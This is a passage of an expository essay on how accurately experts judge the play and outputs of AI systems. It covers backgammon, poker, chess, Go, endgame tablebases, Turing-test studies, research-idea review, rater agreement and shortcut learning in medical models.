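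TD-Gammon, a neural network that learned backgammon from self-play, rated splitting above slotting. In 1992, Robertie published an article that included TD-Gammon's rollouts of both moves, which favoured splitting. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995), written by the program's creator, reports that a few top players then tried splitting and won tournaments, and that slotting had almost vanished from competition by 1995.

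Some leading players weren't convinced. A player whose slotted checker is hit is more likely to end up in a back game, holding points deep in the opponent's territory and waiting for a late chance to hit. The early programs played back games badly, so they might have undervalued any move that led to one. Kit Woolsey, one of the world's top-rated players, gave the same warning in *Opening Rolls* (Woolsey, 1995), a reply to someone who had read Tesauro's article. He also gave his own summary of the rollouts from three programs.

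*Rollouts of Opening Moves* allows a comparison with a later program, GNU Backgammon. It reports results from 2006, with 46,656 playouts for each of the main moves. The results are in equity, the average number of points a player can expect to win per game.

| Opening roll | Woolsey's summary in 1995 | Slot, 2006 | Split, 2006 | Better move in 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-1 | About equal | +0.0088 | +0.0045 | Slot, by 0.0043 |
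| 4-1 | Split clearly better | −0.0063 | +0.0024 | Split, by 0.0087 |
| 5-1 | Split a bit better | −0.0031 | +0.0056 | Split, by 0.0087 |

The standard error of each figure in *Rollouts of Opening Moves* is below 0.001, so chance is unlikely to explain even the smallest gap. According to The Gammon Press, the newer program eXtreme Gammon also prefers to slot with a 2-1. The old experts were therefore wrong about two of the three rolls, and those who copied TD-Gammon were wrong about the third. Woolsey's more cautious summary was nearly right about all three.

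These errors are all small, since every gap is less than a hundredth of a point per game. Robertie calls slotting with a 4-1 wrong by a substantial margin and slotting with a 5-1 a reasonable alternative, but the gap was the same for both in the 2006 rollouts. He may have relied on a different program, or on games with the doubling cube, which lets players raise the stakes and was not used in the 2006 rollouts.

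The sceptics' argument also exposes a weakness in using an engine to check itself. Tesauro acknowledges that TD-Gammon's estimates were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, but explains that it could still rank moves well because the positions after two candidate moves usually look alike. The network makes much the same error in both, and the errors cancel. But they won't cancel if one move leads more often to a type of position that the program plays badly. Suppose the network undervalued back games by a tenth of a point on average, and slotting led to a back game in an extra 5 per cent of games. Slotting would then look 0.005 points worse than it was, which is more than the gap for the 2-1 roll.

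Experts seem to have made a larger mistake in the final of the 1988 World Cup of Backgammon. Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, rolled a double 4. He hit an opposing checker with two of his own and used the other two 4s to make a block on his 7-point. Three world-class commentators, including Robertie, approved. TD-Gammon later recommended using the last two 4s to bring his two rearmost checkers forward instead. Players would traditionally have rejected this because it gives up a position they considered a better defensive base. In TD-Gammon's rollout, its move was better by nearly a tenth of a point, more than ten times any of the gaps in the table.

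TD-Gammon was evaluating its own recommendation here, but Tesauro reports that most experts accepted the result. The three commentators' approval added little evidence beyond Sylvester's own opinion, because all four had learned from the same tradition.

### Very large bets in poker

In 2015, four professional poker players played a total of 80,000 hands against Claudico, a Carnegie Mellon University program for heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em. In this two-player game, each player has two hidden cards, shares up to five more with the opponent, and can bet any amount up to all their chips. People usually bet between half the pot and the whole pot, but Claudico sometimes bet many times as much. Doug Polk, one of the four, said that risking $19,000 to win a $700 pot "just isn't something that a person would do".

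Polk was right about people, and the bet looks absurd if one considers only the hand in which it happened. But suppose that a player makes this bet in the final round, sometimes with an unbeatable hand and sometimes as a bluff. Let the pot be *p* and the bet *b*. An opponent who calls wins *p* + *b* against a bluff and loses *b* otherwise. Calling therefore breaks even when the proportion of bluffs is

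$$\frac{b}{2b + p} = \frac{19{,}000}{38{,}700} \approx 0.49$$

If slightly fewer than half of these bets are bluffs, the opponent does best to fold every time, and the bettor wins the pot even with worthless cards. Nobody can therefore tell from one hand whether such a bet is sound, because that depends on which other hands the player would bet the same way. The player also needs enough unbeatable hands to make the plan worth using, and must give up smaller bets that the opponent would call more often.

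The professionals beat Claudico by 732,713 chips, or about 9 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind, a forced bet, was 100 chips). The university's researchers called the result a statistical tie. In January 2017 their next program, Libratus, played 120,000 hands against four leading professionals and won by 1,766,250 chips, or nearly 15 big blinds per 100 hands. Libratus also made very large bets, which professionals began to study and use.

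This shows that very large bets can be part of a winning strategy, but it doesn't prove that Claudico's bets were good. Libratus had a much better method for working out its play in the later rounds, and may have chosen better hands for its bluffs. The professionals may have been right about the bets they saw, and were wrong only if they dismissed all bets of that size. To settle this, a researcher would have to calculate how much a perfect opponent could win against Claudico's whole pattern of betting.

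### Faulty moves that looked deep

Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, lost the first game of its 1997 match against Garry Kasparov. On its 44th move, in an already lost position, it moved a rook for no obvious reason, and its operators resigned a move later. The usual account of what followed comes from Nate Silver's book *The Signal and the Noise* (2012). Kasparov and his assistant Frederic Friedel were puzzled that a computer would play so badly. They found that the more natural rook move also lost, to a checkmate some 20 moves away, and concluded that Deep Blue had calculated the mate and rejected that line.

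Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, told Silver that the move had come from a bug. The program had failed to choose a move in the normal way and picked one at random instead. If so, Kasparov was right at first to judge the move bad. His mistake was to explain it by crediting the machine with extraordinary foresight. The long checkmate made this explanation seem plausible because a very powerful searcher could have found it, but that didn't show that Deep Blue had. To test the explanation, he would have needed other positions in which Deep Blue avoided a similarly distant loss.

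It is less clear whether the move affected the match. Kasparov resigned the second game in a position that analysts soon found he could have drawn, then lost the match 3½ to 2½. Silver suggests that the bug had convinced him that the machine could calculate further ahead than it could. Kasparov has denied that anxiety about the machine explains his decline. His public complaints at the time were about the second game, in which Deep Blue played a quiet bishop move that seemed too human for a computer instead of taking a chance to win pawns. That game alone could have made him fear the machine. The story about the bug also rests largely on recollections that Silver published 15 years later.

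A more complicated misjudgment came from the fourth game, Lee Sedol's only win against AlphaGo. AlphaGo had a good position until move 78, when Lee wedged a white stone between two black ones. AlphaGo replied with a mistake, and Lee won. Redmond said afterwards that move 78 was "really brilliant" and had enabled Lee to win.

Redmond had changed his mind by the next day. *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (Garlock, 2016) describes a walk around Seoul during which he was still working through the variations. He had reviewed the main points with the DeepMind team after the game and again at breakfast, and he was now convinced that Lee's move didn't work and that AlphaGo could have refuted it. He had made his first comment just after Lee's victory, when outcome bias would have made the move look better.

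Both of his opinions can be reasonable, because "brilliant" can mean different things. A move that loses to the best reply can still be the best chance for a player who is behind, if that reply is hard to find. AlphaGo, which had beaten Lee three times, didn't find it. IT Brew's *Where does AlphaGo go now* (2025) reports that DeepMind's researchers searched for a bug and found none. One of them, Ioannis Antonoglou, still credits Lee's move.

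DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, said that AlphaGo had given Lee's move about a one-in-10,000 chance of coming from a human, about the same as move 37. AlphaGo's search used the same kind of probabilities for its opponent's moves, so it had probably spent little time on this one before Lee played it. Hassabis also posted during the game that AlphaGo had made its mistake on move 79 but had only come to "that realisation" around move 87. He then explained that by "realisation" he meant that the network's estimate of its winning chances had been about 70 per cent at move 79 and had dropped sharply at move 87. This is a good way to attribute a realisation to a program, because anyone with the program's records can check it.

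After move 37, people had a reason to hesitate before calling any strange AlphaGo move bad, and the effect is visible in the fifth game. Redmond said AlphaGo's move 48 looked like a mistake, similar to the one in the fourth game. Google agreed that an early move had looked like a mistake, but added that it might have been "a creative and effective new move". Hassabis had been blunter during the game, posting that AlphaGo had made a bad mistake early on because it didn't know a well-known tactic. AlphaGo still won, which made it easier to believe that the move had been creative rather than mistaken.

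### Experts who judged correctly

Woolsey formed his view of TD-Gammon by analysing dozens of its games and checking every difficult decision with rollouts. In the written assessment that Tesauro quotes, he called the program's positional judgment "far better than mine". He thought the program was especially strong at choosing between bold and safe plays. He also named the kinds of position in which people could still do better, such as bringing the last checkers home past an opposing block. In these positions a person can calculate the probabilities that the network only estimates.

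Other evidence supports this list of weaknesses. Robertie separately identified small technical errors in TD-Gammon's endgames, and Tesauro expected that looking one roll further ahead would remove many of them, as it should if they came from too little calculation. *The neural net backgammon programs*, a web page that draws on Woolsey's findings, adds that TD-Gammon accepted too many offers to double the stakes in certain positions because it underestimated its chance of a heavy loss.

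Woolsey's praise is harder to confirm, because TD-Gammon may have done the rollouts of its own decisions. But his method was much better than relying on a general impression. He looked at many games, checked individual moves, and sorted his conclusions by type of position, so that others could test each one.

Robertie also estimated that version 2.1 of TD-Gammon was within a few hundredths of a point per game of the world's best players. He had just beaten it by a single point over 40 games, which is consistent with his estimate, but 40 games are too few to establish it. If the result of one game typically varies by about two points, the standard error over 40 games is 2/√40, or about 0.3 points per game. His estimate therefore depended on his reading of the moves, which may well have been a better guide than the score.

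Woolsey went beyond his evidence when he wrote that the program learned from experience in much the same way as people do. Rollouts can show that a program chooses good moves, but not whether it learned to choose them as people do.

He also said that TD-Gammon preferred slow positional games while its rival JellyFish preferred to attack, and that each was stronger in the type of game it preferred. *The neural net backgammon programs*, which reports his comments, calls this puzzling because both programs simply choose the move with the highest estimated value. It speculates that a program that plays one type of position well will win more of those games in training, so its estimates for them rise and it steers towards them. Comparing a program's estimates with independent rollouts for both types of position could test this explanation.

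Redmond also got a lot right during the AlphaGo match, including the doubtful move in the fifth game and the flaw in Lee's move 78. In a later commentary quoted in the American Go E-Journal, he said he didn't understand one of AlphaGo's opening moves and didn't like it. He added that he might change his mind, "but for now I'm going to say it's a bad move". A verdict like this is useful because it is definite enough to be wrong and shows how confident he was.

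### Why famous cases can't give an error rate

The table sorts the main cases by what experts thought and what later evidence suggests. Move 37 appears twice because experts changed their opinion of it during the game.

| | Experts praised or accepted the move | Experts doubted or dismissed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Later evidence supports the move** | Move 37, by the end of the game; TD-Gammon's choices between bold and safe plays | Move 37, at first sight; TD-Gammon's split with a 4-1; very large poker bets in general |
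| **Later evidence suggests it was faulty or ordinary** | Deep Blue's 44th move; Lee's move 78, just after the game; TD-Gammon's split with a 2-1 | AlphaGo's move 79; TD-Gammon's technical endgame play |

Counting the entries in each cell wouldn't measure how often experts are wrong, since people remember these cases largely because somebody was wrong, or seemed to be. People don't keep retelling cases in which a commentator called a good move good.

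This kind of selection can have an enormous effect. Let *e* be the proportion of expert verdicts that are wrong, and suppose that a wrong verdict is *k* times as likely to become famous as a correct one. The proportion of famous verdicts that are wrong is then

$$\frac{ke}{ke + (1 - e)}$$

Suppose a wrong verdict is 100 times as likely to become famous as a right one. If experts are wrong 1 per cent of the time, about half of the famous verdicts will be wrong. If they are wrong 20 per cent of the time, 96 per cent will be. Nobody knows the real ratio, so a list of famous mistakes could come from experts who are nearly always right or from experts who are often wrong.

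How well known a mistake becomes doesn't depend on its size either. Many backgammon players used to play an opening 5-3 by bringing down two separate checkers instead of making a point. In the 2006 rollouts, this lost 0.06 points, about seven times as much as slotting with a 4-1. Woolsey had already called the old 5-3 play "vastly inferior" in 1995, but the story people tell about TD-Gammon is about slotting.

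The five games between AlphaGo and Lee lasted 1,033 moves, but most retellings mention two or three. Redmond commented on the games for hours, and the recordings survive. A researcher could write down all his verdicts, including those on routine moves, and score them with a current engine.

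## How accurate are expert verdicts when the right answer is known?

Chess endgames provide some of the best evidence of how often experts are wrong. Experts published opinions on thousands of positions with few pieces long before anyone could compute the answers, and tablebases now give the exact result of each position.

### Endgames that experts had misjudged

For more than a century, chess specialists believed that a king and two bishops couldn't generally beat a king and knight. They thought the defender was safe in a formation that Kling and Horwitz had published in 1851, with the knight near a corner and the king beside it. In 1983 Ken Thompson of Bell Labs computed the whole ending, about 250 million positions, and found that the bishops win from all but a few elementary or bizarre ones. They can drive the defender out of the 1851 formation, though winning from there takes more than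 20 moves that appear in no textbook.

Experts were wrong about nearly every position in the ending, but these errors all came from a single mistake. Each new author copied it from the last, so their agreement added almost no evidence to the original analysis.

John Roycroft, who edited the endgame magazine *EG*, let researchers test him against such databases. He claimed to have mastered the ending of rook against knight, and in a 1980 test he played its winning positions without error. He then prepared for two bishops against knight, first with 12 sample lines from the database and later with unlimited access. Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988) report in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* that he achieved only partial mastery.

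Michie and Hayes-Michie also describe an experiment on how experts explain play. They sent 13 chess masters and endgame specialists a 71-move win with a queen against two bishops, another ending where a computer had shown the books to be wrong. The database guaranteed that both sides had played perfectly, so the experts only had to describe the main features of the play. As a guide, they received Roycroft's division of the earlier ending into five phases.

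Only three experts replied. The first saw no distinct phases, the second saw four, with breaks at moves 5, 24 and 60, and the third saw three, with breaks after moves 10 and 43. The first thought White's king did little, while the second thought one whole phase consisted of bringing it to the centre. The second also doubted his own account. He asked whether the phases were "really there" and wrote that people "invent" them when they translate such play for humans.

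These experts knew that every move was right, but they still explained the moves differently. Confirming an expert's verdict therefore does little to confirm the explanation that comes with it. However, three replies are too few to estimate an error rate, and people can divide the same game in several useful ways.

One of the three pointed out that the database seemed to confirm a draw that del Rio and Lolli had found in this ending in the 1760s. They could analyse that specific position in depth and judged it correctly, while later books misjudged the ending as a whole.

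### How many published solutions were wrong?

Endgame studies, which are composed chess puzzles, provide a known total of expert verdicts from which to calculate an error rate. The composer states that White can win or draw and publishes moves meant to prove it. *Endgame Table Testing of Studies* (van der Heijden, Bleicher and Haworth, 2010) used tablebases to check 24,669 studies in which White is supposed to win and the main line reaches a position with six pieces or fewer. If the solution is sound, every position along that line must be a win for White.

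In 1,479 of the chess studies where White is supposed to win, at least one position wasn't a win. Copying errors in the collection explained 163 of these, which leaves 1,316 faulty solutions, or 5.3 per cent. Nobody had reported 662 of these faults before, so readers, competition judges and earlier computer checks had missed about half of them, even though people publish studies for others to solve. In studies where White is supposed to draw, van der Heijden and colleagues found some 1,500 faults, of which a similar proportion, about 700, were new.

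The true error rate is probably higher than 5.3 per cent. A six-piece tablebase can't detect a mistake made while seven or more pieces remain, and it may miss a mistake in a side variation if researchers check only the main line. Haworth, Van der Heijden and Bleicher (2013), in *The data-mining of studies database 'HHdbIV'*, stress that a later check of the same kind had this limit. In that edition of the collection, tablebases contradicted the stated results of 3,068 studies, some because of data-entry errors. That is 4 per cent of the collection's 76,132 studies (Bleicher and Haworth, *Data-mining chess databases*), but the total includes studies that never reach a position with few enough pieces to check.

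People can also be wrong when they correct an expert. Chess players call a flaw in an endgame study a "cook", and ChessBase's *cooks and finds with 8 piece tablebases* describes a study whose published cook turned out to be wrong.

Commentators may make errors more or less often than composers do. Composers look for surprising positions in which a single move can change the result, and these are harder to judge than most positions in ordinary games. But composers can analyse for weeks and move the pieces around, while a live commentator has seconds. The collection's main advantage over a list of famous mistakes is that it includes both correct and incorrect studies. According to ChessBase's *Harold van der Heijden*, the edition released in December 2025 contains more than 100,000 studies, including incorrect ones.

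### Can players tell a human from an engine?

Researchers can also score opinions about whether chess play looks human if they know who made the moves. In *Turing Tests in Chess* (Eisma, Koerts and de Winter, 2024), 24 club players each played eight games against hidden opponents. The players' average rating was 1564 on the chess site Lichess's scale for fast games, far below master strength.

Each player played two games against each of four opponents. One was a man rated 1136, who was the human opponent for every player. Another was Maia, a neural network trained on millions of human games to predict the moves of players rated around 1100, including their mistakes. The other two were Stockfish at full strength and Stockfish at level 4 of 20, a setting that makes it occasionally play an inferior move.

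Each game began at move 10 from a different, roughly equal position. The players played White and had five minutes for the whole game. Their opponent always took about 10 seconds a move, so that speed wouldn't reveal an engine. During play, the players thought aloud about their moves and what their opponent might be. After each game, they said whether they had faced a human or an engine.

| Opponent | Called an engine | Called human | Correct |
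|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 14 | 34 | 71% |
| Maia | 15 | 33 | 31% |
| Stockfish, level 4 | 30 | 18 | 63% |
| Stockfish, full strength | 36 | 12 | 75% |

Of the 192 verdicts, 115 (60 per cent) were correct. Someone who answered "engine" every time would have scored 75 per cent, because three of the four opponents were engines. The players didn't know this proportion, because the researchers had told them it might vary, so the overall score isn't a fair measure of their skill.

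The players wrongly called the human an engine 29 per cent of the time, so a fairer measure is how much more often than that they called each program an engine. The difference was 46 percentage points for full-strength Stockfish, 33 for the weakened version, and only 2 for Maia. The standard error for Maia was about 9 points, so the players showed no sign of being able to tell it from a person. They were about as confident in their verdicts on Maia as in the others.

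Even the players' success in identifying Stockfish may not show that they recognised an engine's style. They mostly beat the human and Maia and mostly lost to full-strength Stockfish. A player who ignored style and assumed that any opponent who beat them decisively was an engine would have given similar answers. Eisma and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate style from strength, and recommend repeating the experiment with evenly matched opponents.

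Better players tended more often to recognise full-strength Stockfish and to mistake Maia for a human. The correlation between a player's rating and answering "human" was −0.37 for Stockfish and 0.38 for Maia. With 24 players, a correlation must exceed about 0.40 in size to be statistically significant, so neither is. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Maia runs from roughly −0.03 to 0.68, so the true correlation could be strong or close to zero.

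Players' verdicts were unreliable because they drew opposite conclusions from the same behaviour. Eisma and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4o, summarise the reasons players gave. Some players decided that the weakened Stockfish was an engine because it missed obvious checkmates, while others thought a computer wouldn't miss them and decided it was human. The human's simple mistakes convinced most players that he was human, but made others suspect a weak engine. Eisma and colleagues compare this with an earlier experiment on a self-driving car, in which some observers took hard braking as a sign of a human driver and others as a sign of a computer.

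The players' comments during the games may have been more informative than the reasons they gave. They used words such as "strange", "weird" and "random" more often against the weakened Stockfish than against any other opponent. They apparently noticed something unusual about its moves, but still called it human in 18 of 48 games. *Assessing perceived Humanness of Artificial Intelligence in Chess* (Koerts, 2024) also looked for signs of recognition in the players' eye movements and pupils, but found no significant differences between opponents.

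### Predicting which research ideas will work

In chess, the answer already exists when the expert gives a verdict, but researchers who judge a proposed experiment have to predict its result. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested such predictions in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, using 43 ideas for improving language models through better prompts. Human researchers wrote 19 of the ideas, and a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the other 24.

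In an earlier study, experts had rated the ideas without knowing who wrote them. Si and colleagues then randomly assigned each idea to a researcher, who spent an average of 103 hours carrying it out and wrote a short paper on the results. A new group of 58 reviewers rated these papers, again without knowing where the ideas came from. The table shows average scores out of 10 before and after the work, and how strongly the two scores correlate across ideas.

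| Rating | Human ideas, before and after | Correlation | AI ideas, before and after | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91, 4.90 | −0.08 | 5.78, 4.73 | −0.02 |
| Excitement | 4.40, 4.48 | 0.21 | 5.65, 3.90 | −0.32 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83, 4.78 | 0.02 | 6.00, 4.13 | 0.17 |
| Overall | 4.60, 3.97 | 0.16 | 5.38, 3.41 | −0.09 |

The first reviewers had rated the AI's ideas significantly higher than the human ones on all four measures. After the work, the AI's ideas scored lower on all four, though not significantly when each idea counted once. The AI's ideas lost between 1.0 and 1.8 points more than the human ideas did, and this difference was significant.

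Effectiveness is the clearest test of prediction. Reviewers expected human ideas to score 4.83 on average, and the actual average was 4.78. But the correlation between expected and actual scores was only 0.02, so the reviewers showed no ability to tell which of those ideas would work. A researcher who compared only the averages would have concluded that the reviewers were excellent judges.

These correlations are uncertain because there were so few ideas. For the effectiveness of human ideas, a 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.44 to 0.47. Inconsistent ratings also weaken a correlation. If *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the reliabilities of the two sets of scores, then

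$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_1R_2}$$

If both measures had a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.4 would appear as 0.2, so the reviewers may have had some foresight that the study couldn't detect.

The later scores are also expert opinions, so they aren't ground truth as a tablebase is. The second group may have applied stricter standards, and the overall score fell even for human ideas. But stricter standards alone wouldn't explain why scores for the AI's ideas fell so much further. Researchers spent about 19 fewer hours on the average AI idea, which may have hurt its results. They also replaced human evaluation with automatic scoring in six of the AI projects, but Si and colleagues found the same pattern without those six.

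The first reviewers often assumed that a method would work. One wrote that the outcome was "pretty hard to predict" but that the project would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded. Reviewers of the finished work could see whether the experiments had succeeded, and they also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements. The study provides little evidence about newer AI systems, which are far more capable than the one that produced these ideas. It provides stronger evidence that the first reviewers were much too optimistic about one kind of idea and couldn't have known it from the proposals.

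### What agreement between experts measures

When researchers can't check verdicts against the truth, they often report inter-rater agreement instead. Two studies from 2026 show how much it can vary. In one, *Eval-Actions* by Liu, Sheng and colleagues, ten experts watched videos of robots doing tasks such as stacking bowls and scored each attempt from 1 to 10. The rank correlation between each expert's ranking of the attempts and the average ranking from the other nine averaged 0.91, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones.

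Yao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis*, asked two experts to rate 21 AI-written plans for research on lung cancer. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which was 0.88 for a single expert in the robot study but −0.15 for the medical plans. It estimates the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items:

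$$ICC = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{items}} + \sigma^2_{\text{judges}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

The first variance measures how much the items differ in quality as the judges see it. The second measures how much some judges score higher than others overall, and the third covers the remaining disagreement. The true variances can't be negative, but an estimate of the first can be. Researchers estimate it by taking the variation in the items' average scores and subtracting what disagreement alone would produce. If the items are very similar, the result can be negative by chance.

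The intraclass correlation depends on the items as well as the judges. Suppose disagreement between judges contributes a variance of 0.25. If the items have a variance of 2, the correlation is 2/2.25, or 0.89. If the same judges disagree just as much about items with a variance of 0.05, it falls to 0.05/0.30, or 0.17.

This explains some of the gap between the two studies. The robot videos ranged from smooth successes to complete failures, and 37 per cent of the attempts failed. The medical plans were much more alike, with average scores of 5.11 and 5.50 out of 7 for the two types of plan. The two experts typically differed by 0.67 points, so they agreed that most of the plans were fairly good but not on which were better. With only 21 plans, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 0.3.

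The difference still matters for the study's main question, whether giving an AI a package of research instructions improved its plans. The 0.39-point improvement was smaller than the typical disagreement between the experts. Yao and colleagues, whose company made the package, call the result exploratory.

The experts who judged the robots also had more help. They worked from a shared set of criteria, and the researchers told them whether each attempt had succeeded and instructed them to consider success first in ambiguous cases. Success alone had a rank correlation of 0.53 with the experts' average score, so some of their agreement came from information they had all been given. A score computed from physical measurements such as smoothness and time had a correlation of 0.78. This suggests that the experts were responding to real features of the movement, though the criteria included those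 features.

Poor agreement limits how accurate ratings can be, as it does for yes-or-no verdicts. In the standard statistical model, the correlation between one judge's scores and the truth cannot exceed the square root of the judge's reliability. For a reliability of 0.88, the limit is 0.94. Good agreement does not guarantee any minimum level of accuracy.

Rathi, Bergen and Jones, in *Judging the Judges*, provide a case in which researchers could measure both. They gave 50 people transcripts of conversations and asked whether the person answering the questions was a human or an AI. Agreement between these judges, measured by Cohen's kappa, was moderate at 0.54. Kappa is

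$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ the rate expected by chance. A value of 0.54 means that the judges got a little over half of the way from chance agreement to perfect agreement. But only 60 per cent of their verdicts were correct. Always answering "AI" would have scored about 64 per cent.

When researchers told GPT-4o to write informally and make spelling errors, the judges called it human 84 per cent of the time, but they called real people human only 73 per cent of the time. Two judges reading such a GPT-4o transcript independently would both be wrong about 71 per cent of the time and both right only about 3 per cent of the time, so much of their agreement about this AI was on the wrong answer. These judges weren't specialists, but the chess authors who agreed about two bishops against a knight were.

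### When experts judge accurately

In *Competence in Experts* (1992), the psychologist James Shanteau compared fields where experts tend to judge well, such as astronomy, livestock judging and chess, with fields where they tend to judge badly, such as clinical psychology and stockbroking. He argued that much of the difference in accuracy comes from the task. Experts do better when they judge things instead of human behaviour, when similar problems recur, when they can break a problem into parts, and when they find out whether they were right. These features often occur together, so his comparison can't show how much each one matters.

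Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had long disagreed about expert intuition, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed that it can be trusted only if two conditions are met. The environment must be regular enough that cues an expert can notice reliably predict what will happen, and the expert must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback to learn which cues to trust. They warned that people can feel just as confident when these conditions are missing, as the players who judged Maia apparently did.

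Endgames meet the first condition perfectly, since the rules determine the result of every position. Experts still wrongly thought that two bishops against a knight was a draw, probably because they got so little feedback. The ending is rare, and a player who believes it is drawn has little reason to play on and find out otherwise. Even a player who knew how to win might have run out of moves, because the defender can claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move.

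The players in Eisma and colleagues' experiment also had little relevant practice. On a scale from 1 (a few times a year) to 7 (daily), they rated how often they played against people at 5.5 and against engines at 1.5. Online players may also never learn whether an opponent they suspected of using an engine was doing so. Rathi and colleagues' judges got no feedback until the end of the experiment and showed no sign of improving over the 50 transcripts they each judged.

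A new kind of AI can also make the cues that experts rely on less reliable. When engines either played almost perfectly or made bizarre mistakes, ordinary blunders were a fairly good sign of a human player. That sign no longer works because Maia learned to make ordinary blunders. If better players really were more likely to mistake Maia for a human, it may be because they had learned to rely on the old sign more than weaker players had.

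Judging research ideas meets neither condition well. An idea can fail for many reasons that don't appear in the proposal, and results may take months. Reviewers also rarely find out how a rejected idea would have turned out, so they can keep rejecting good ones without learning that they are wrong.

Kahneman and Klein point out that a professional can be skilled at some parts of a job and not at others. Grandmasters learn in every game whether their own moves work, so there is good reason to trust them on the kinds of position they meet often. They get much less feedback when they judge whether a move came from a human. They usually get none when they say what a network understands, because the network plays the same next move whether they were right or wrong.

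## Can experts tell when a system has learned the wrong thing?

When a network gives correct answers, experts have little reason to question what it has learned. It may still have learned a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data for the wrong reason.

Suppose a hospital uses a portable scanner for its sickest patients, and the scanner leaves a mark in the corner of each chest X-ray. The mark appears for 90 per cent of patients with pneumonia and 10 per cent of those without it. A classifier that uses only the mark will be right 90 per cent of the time. Researchers normally test a classifier on data they kept back from training, but if those X-rays come from the same hospital, it will score 90 per cent on them too. It would score higher than one that had learned the real signs of pneumonia and was right 85 per cent of the time. At a hospital that uses this type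 of scanner for everyone, it would diagnose pneumonia in every patient, so if a fifth of them had it, its accuracy would be 20 per cent.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argue that many failures of neural networks are symptoms of shortcut learning, and that animals and students do something similar. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) describes classifiers that gave different answers for the same object in different surroundings. It also cites researchers who blame the usual performance measures for failing to detect such behaviour.

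Testing at a second hospital would expose the scanner mark but not every shortcut. Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, quote an example from Jenna Wiens, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan. If doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women, a model trained on their records could learn that being female lowers the risk. If doctors elsewhere make the same mistake, the model will look accurate there too. Catching the error then takes an expert who can find out what cue the model uses and question it.

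### How doctors explained the asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, researchers on a large American project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, recount what happened. The neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted risk factors. (AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing gives 0.5.)

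A less accurate model expressed what it had learned as readable rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. Caruana remarks in AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that nobody needs medical training to question that rule. But it took the project's doctors to explain it. They said the pattern was probably real, because hospitals consider asthma a serious risk and usually admit such patients at once, often to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than other pneumonia patients. Caruana (2017) adds in his slides that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner.

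No ordinary test could have caught this, as some invented figures show. Suppose that 11 per cent of all pneumonia patients die, but that among those with asthma, 5 per cent die in intensive care and 20 per cent would die at home. If every patient with asthma in the records went to intensive care, a model that predicts 5 per cent for them will be accurate however many records the researchers test it on. A hospital that sent these patients home because of this prediction would quadruple their risk of death.

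The doctors could read what the model had learned directly from the rule. They used their knowledge of how hospitals treat asthma to explain why the rule held in the data. Researchers could easily check this explanation by looking up how many patients with asthma had gone to intensive care and what happened to those who had not.

The neural networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern, and the researchers knew ways to correct it. But they decided not to use the networks on patients because they couldn't tell what else might need correcting. For example, if pregnant women had also received unusually intensive care, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could correct it by changing one weight.

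Caruana and colleagues later returned to data from the project, on 14,199 patients, with a model that experts can read as a set of graphs:

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \ne j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here *E*[*y*] is the predicted chance of death, *g* converts it to a scale on which risks add up, and β₀ is a constant. Each *f*ⱼ is a curve for one fact about the patient, such as age, and each *f*ᵢⱼ covers a pair of facts. The model had 56 such terms. Its AUC of 0.857 was slightly higher than those of the less readable methods it was compared with, so readability did not reduce predictive performance on these data.

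The asthma pattern turned up again, and chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk of death. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier and more aggressive care, but they would investigate before removing the terms. Another graph showed a lower risk for patients whose blood urea hadn't been measured, presumably because doctors don't order the test for people who look healthy. That cue is useful as long as doctors keep ordering the test in the same way.

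All of these patterns attracted attention because they looked odd. Readers of such graphs may overlook a shortcut that fits what they already believe. For example, a lower risk of heart failure in women might not look odd to them.

### Describing what changes a skin classifier's answer

In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) found a way to show doctors the cues an image classifier uses, even though it has no list of rules to read. They studied five classifiers designed to distinguish melanoma, the deadliest skin cancer, from harmless spots that resemble it. Two were smartphone apps for consumers.

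For each classifier, the researchers trained an image generator to redraw a photograph in two versions, one that the classifier would label benign and one that it would label malignant. They trained the generator to keep both versions realistic and close to the original, and to change only what shifted the classifier's output toward the intended label. After discarding flawed images, they gave the pairs in random order to two dermatologists, who worked independently and didn't know which version was which. The dermatologists said which image looked more like melanoma, then described every difference they noticed in their own words. Together they reviewed thousands of images.

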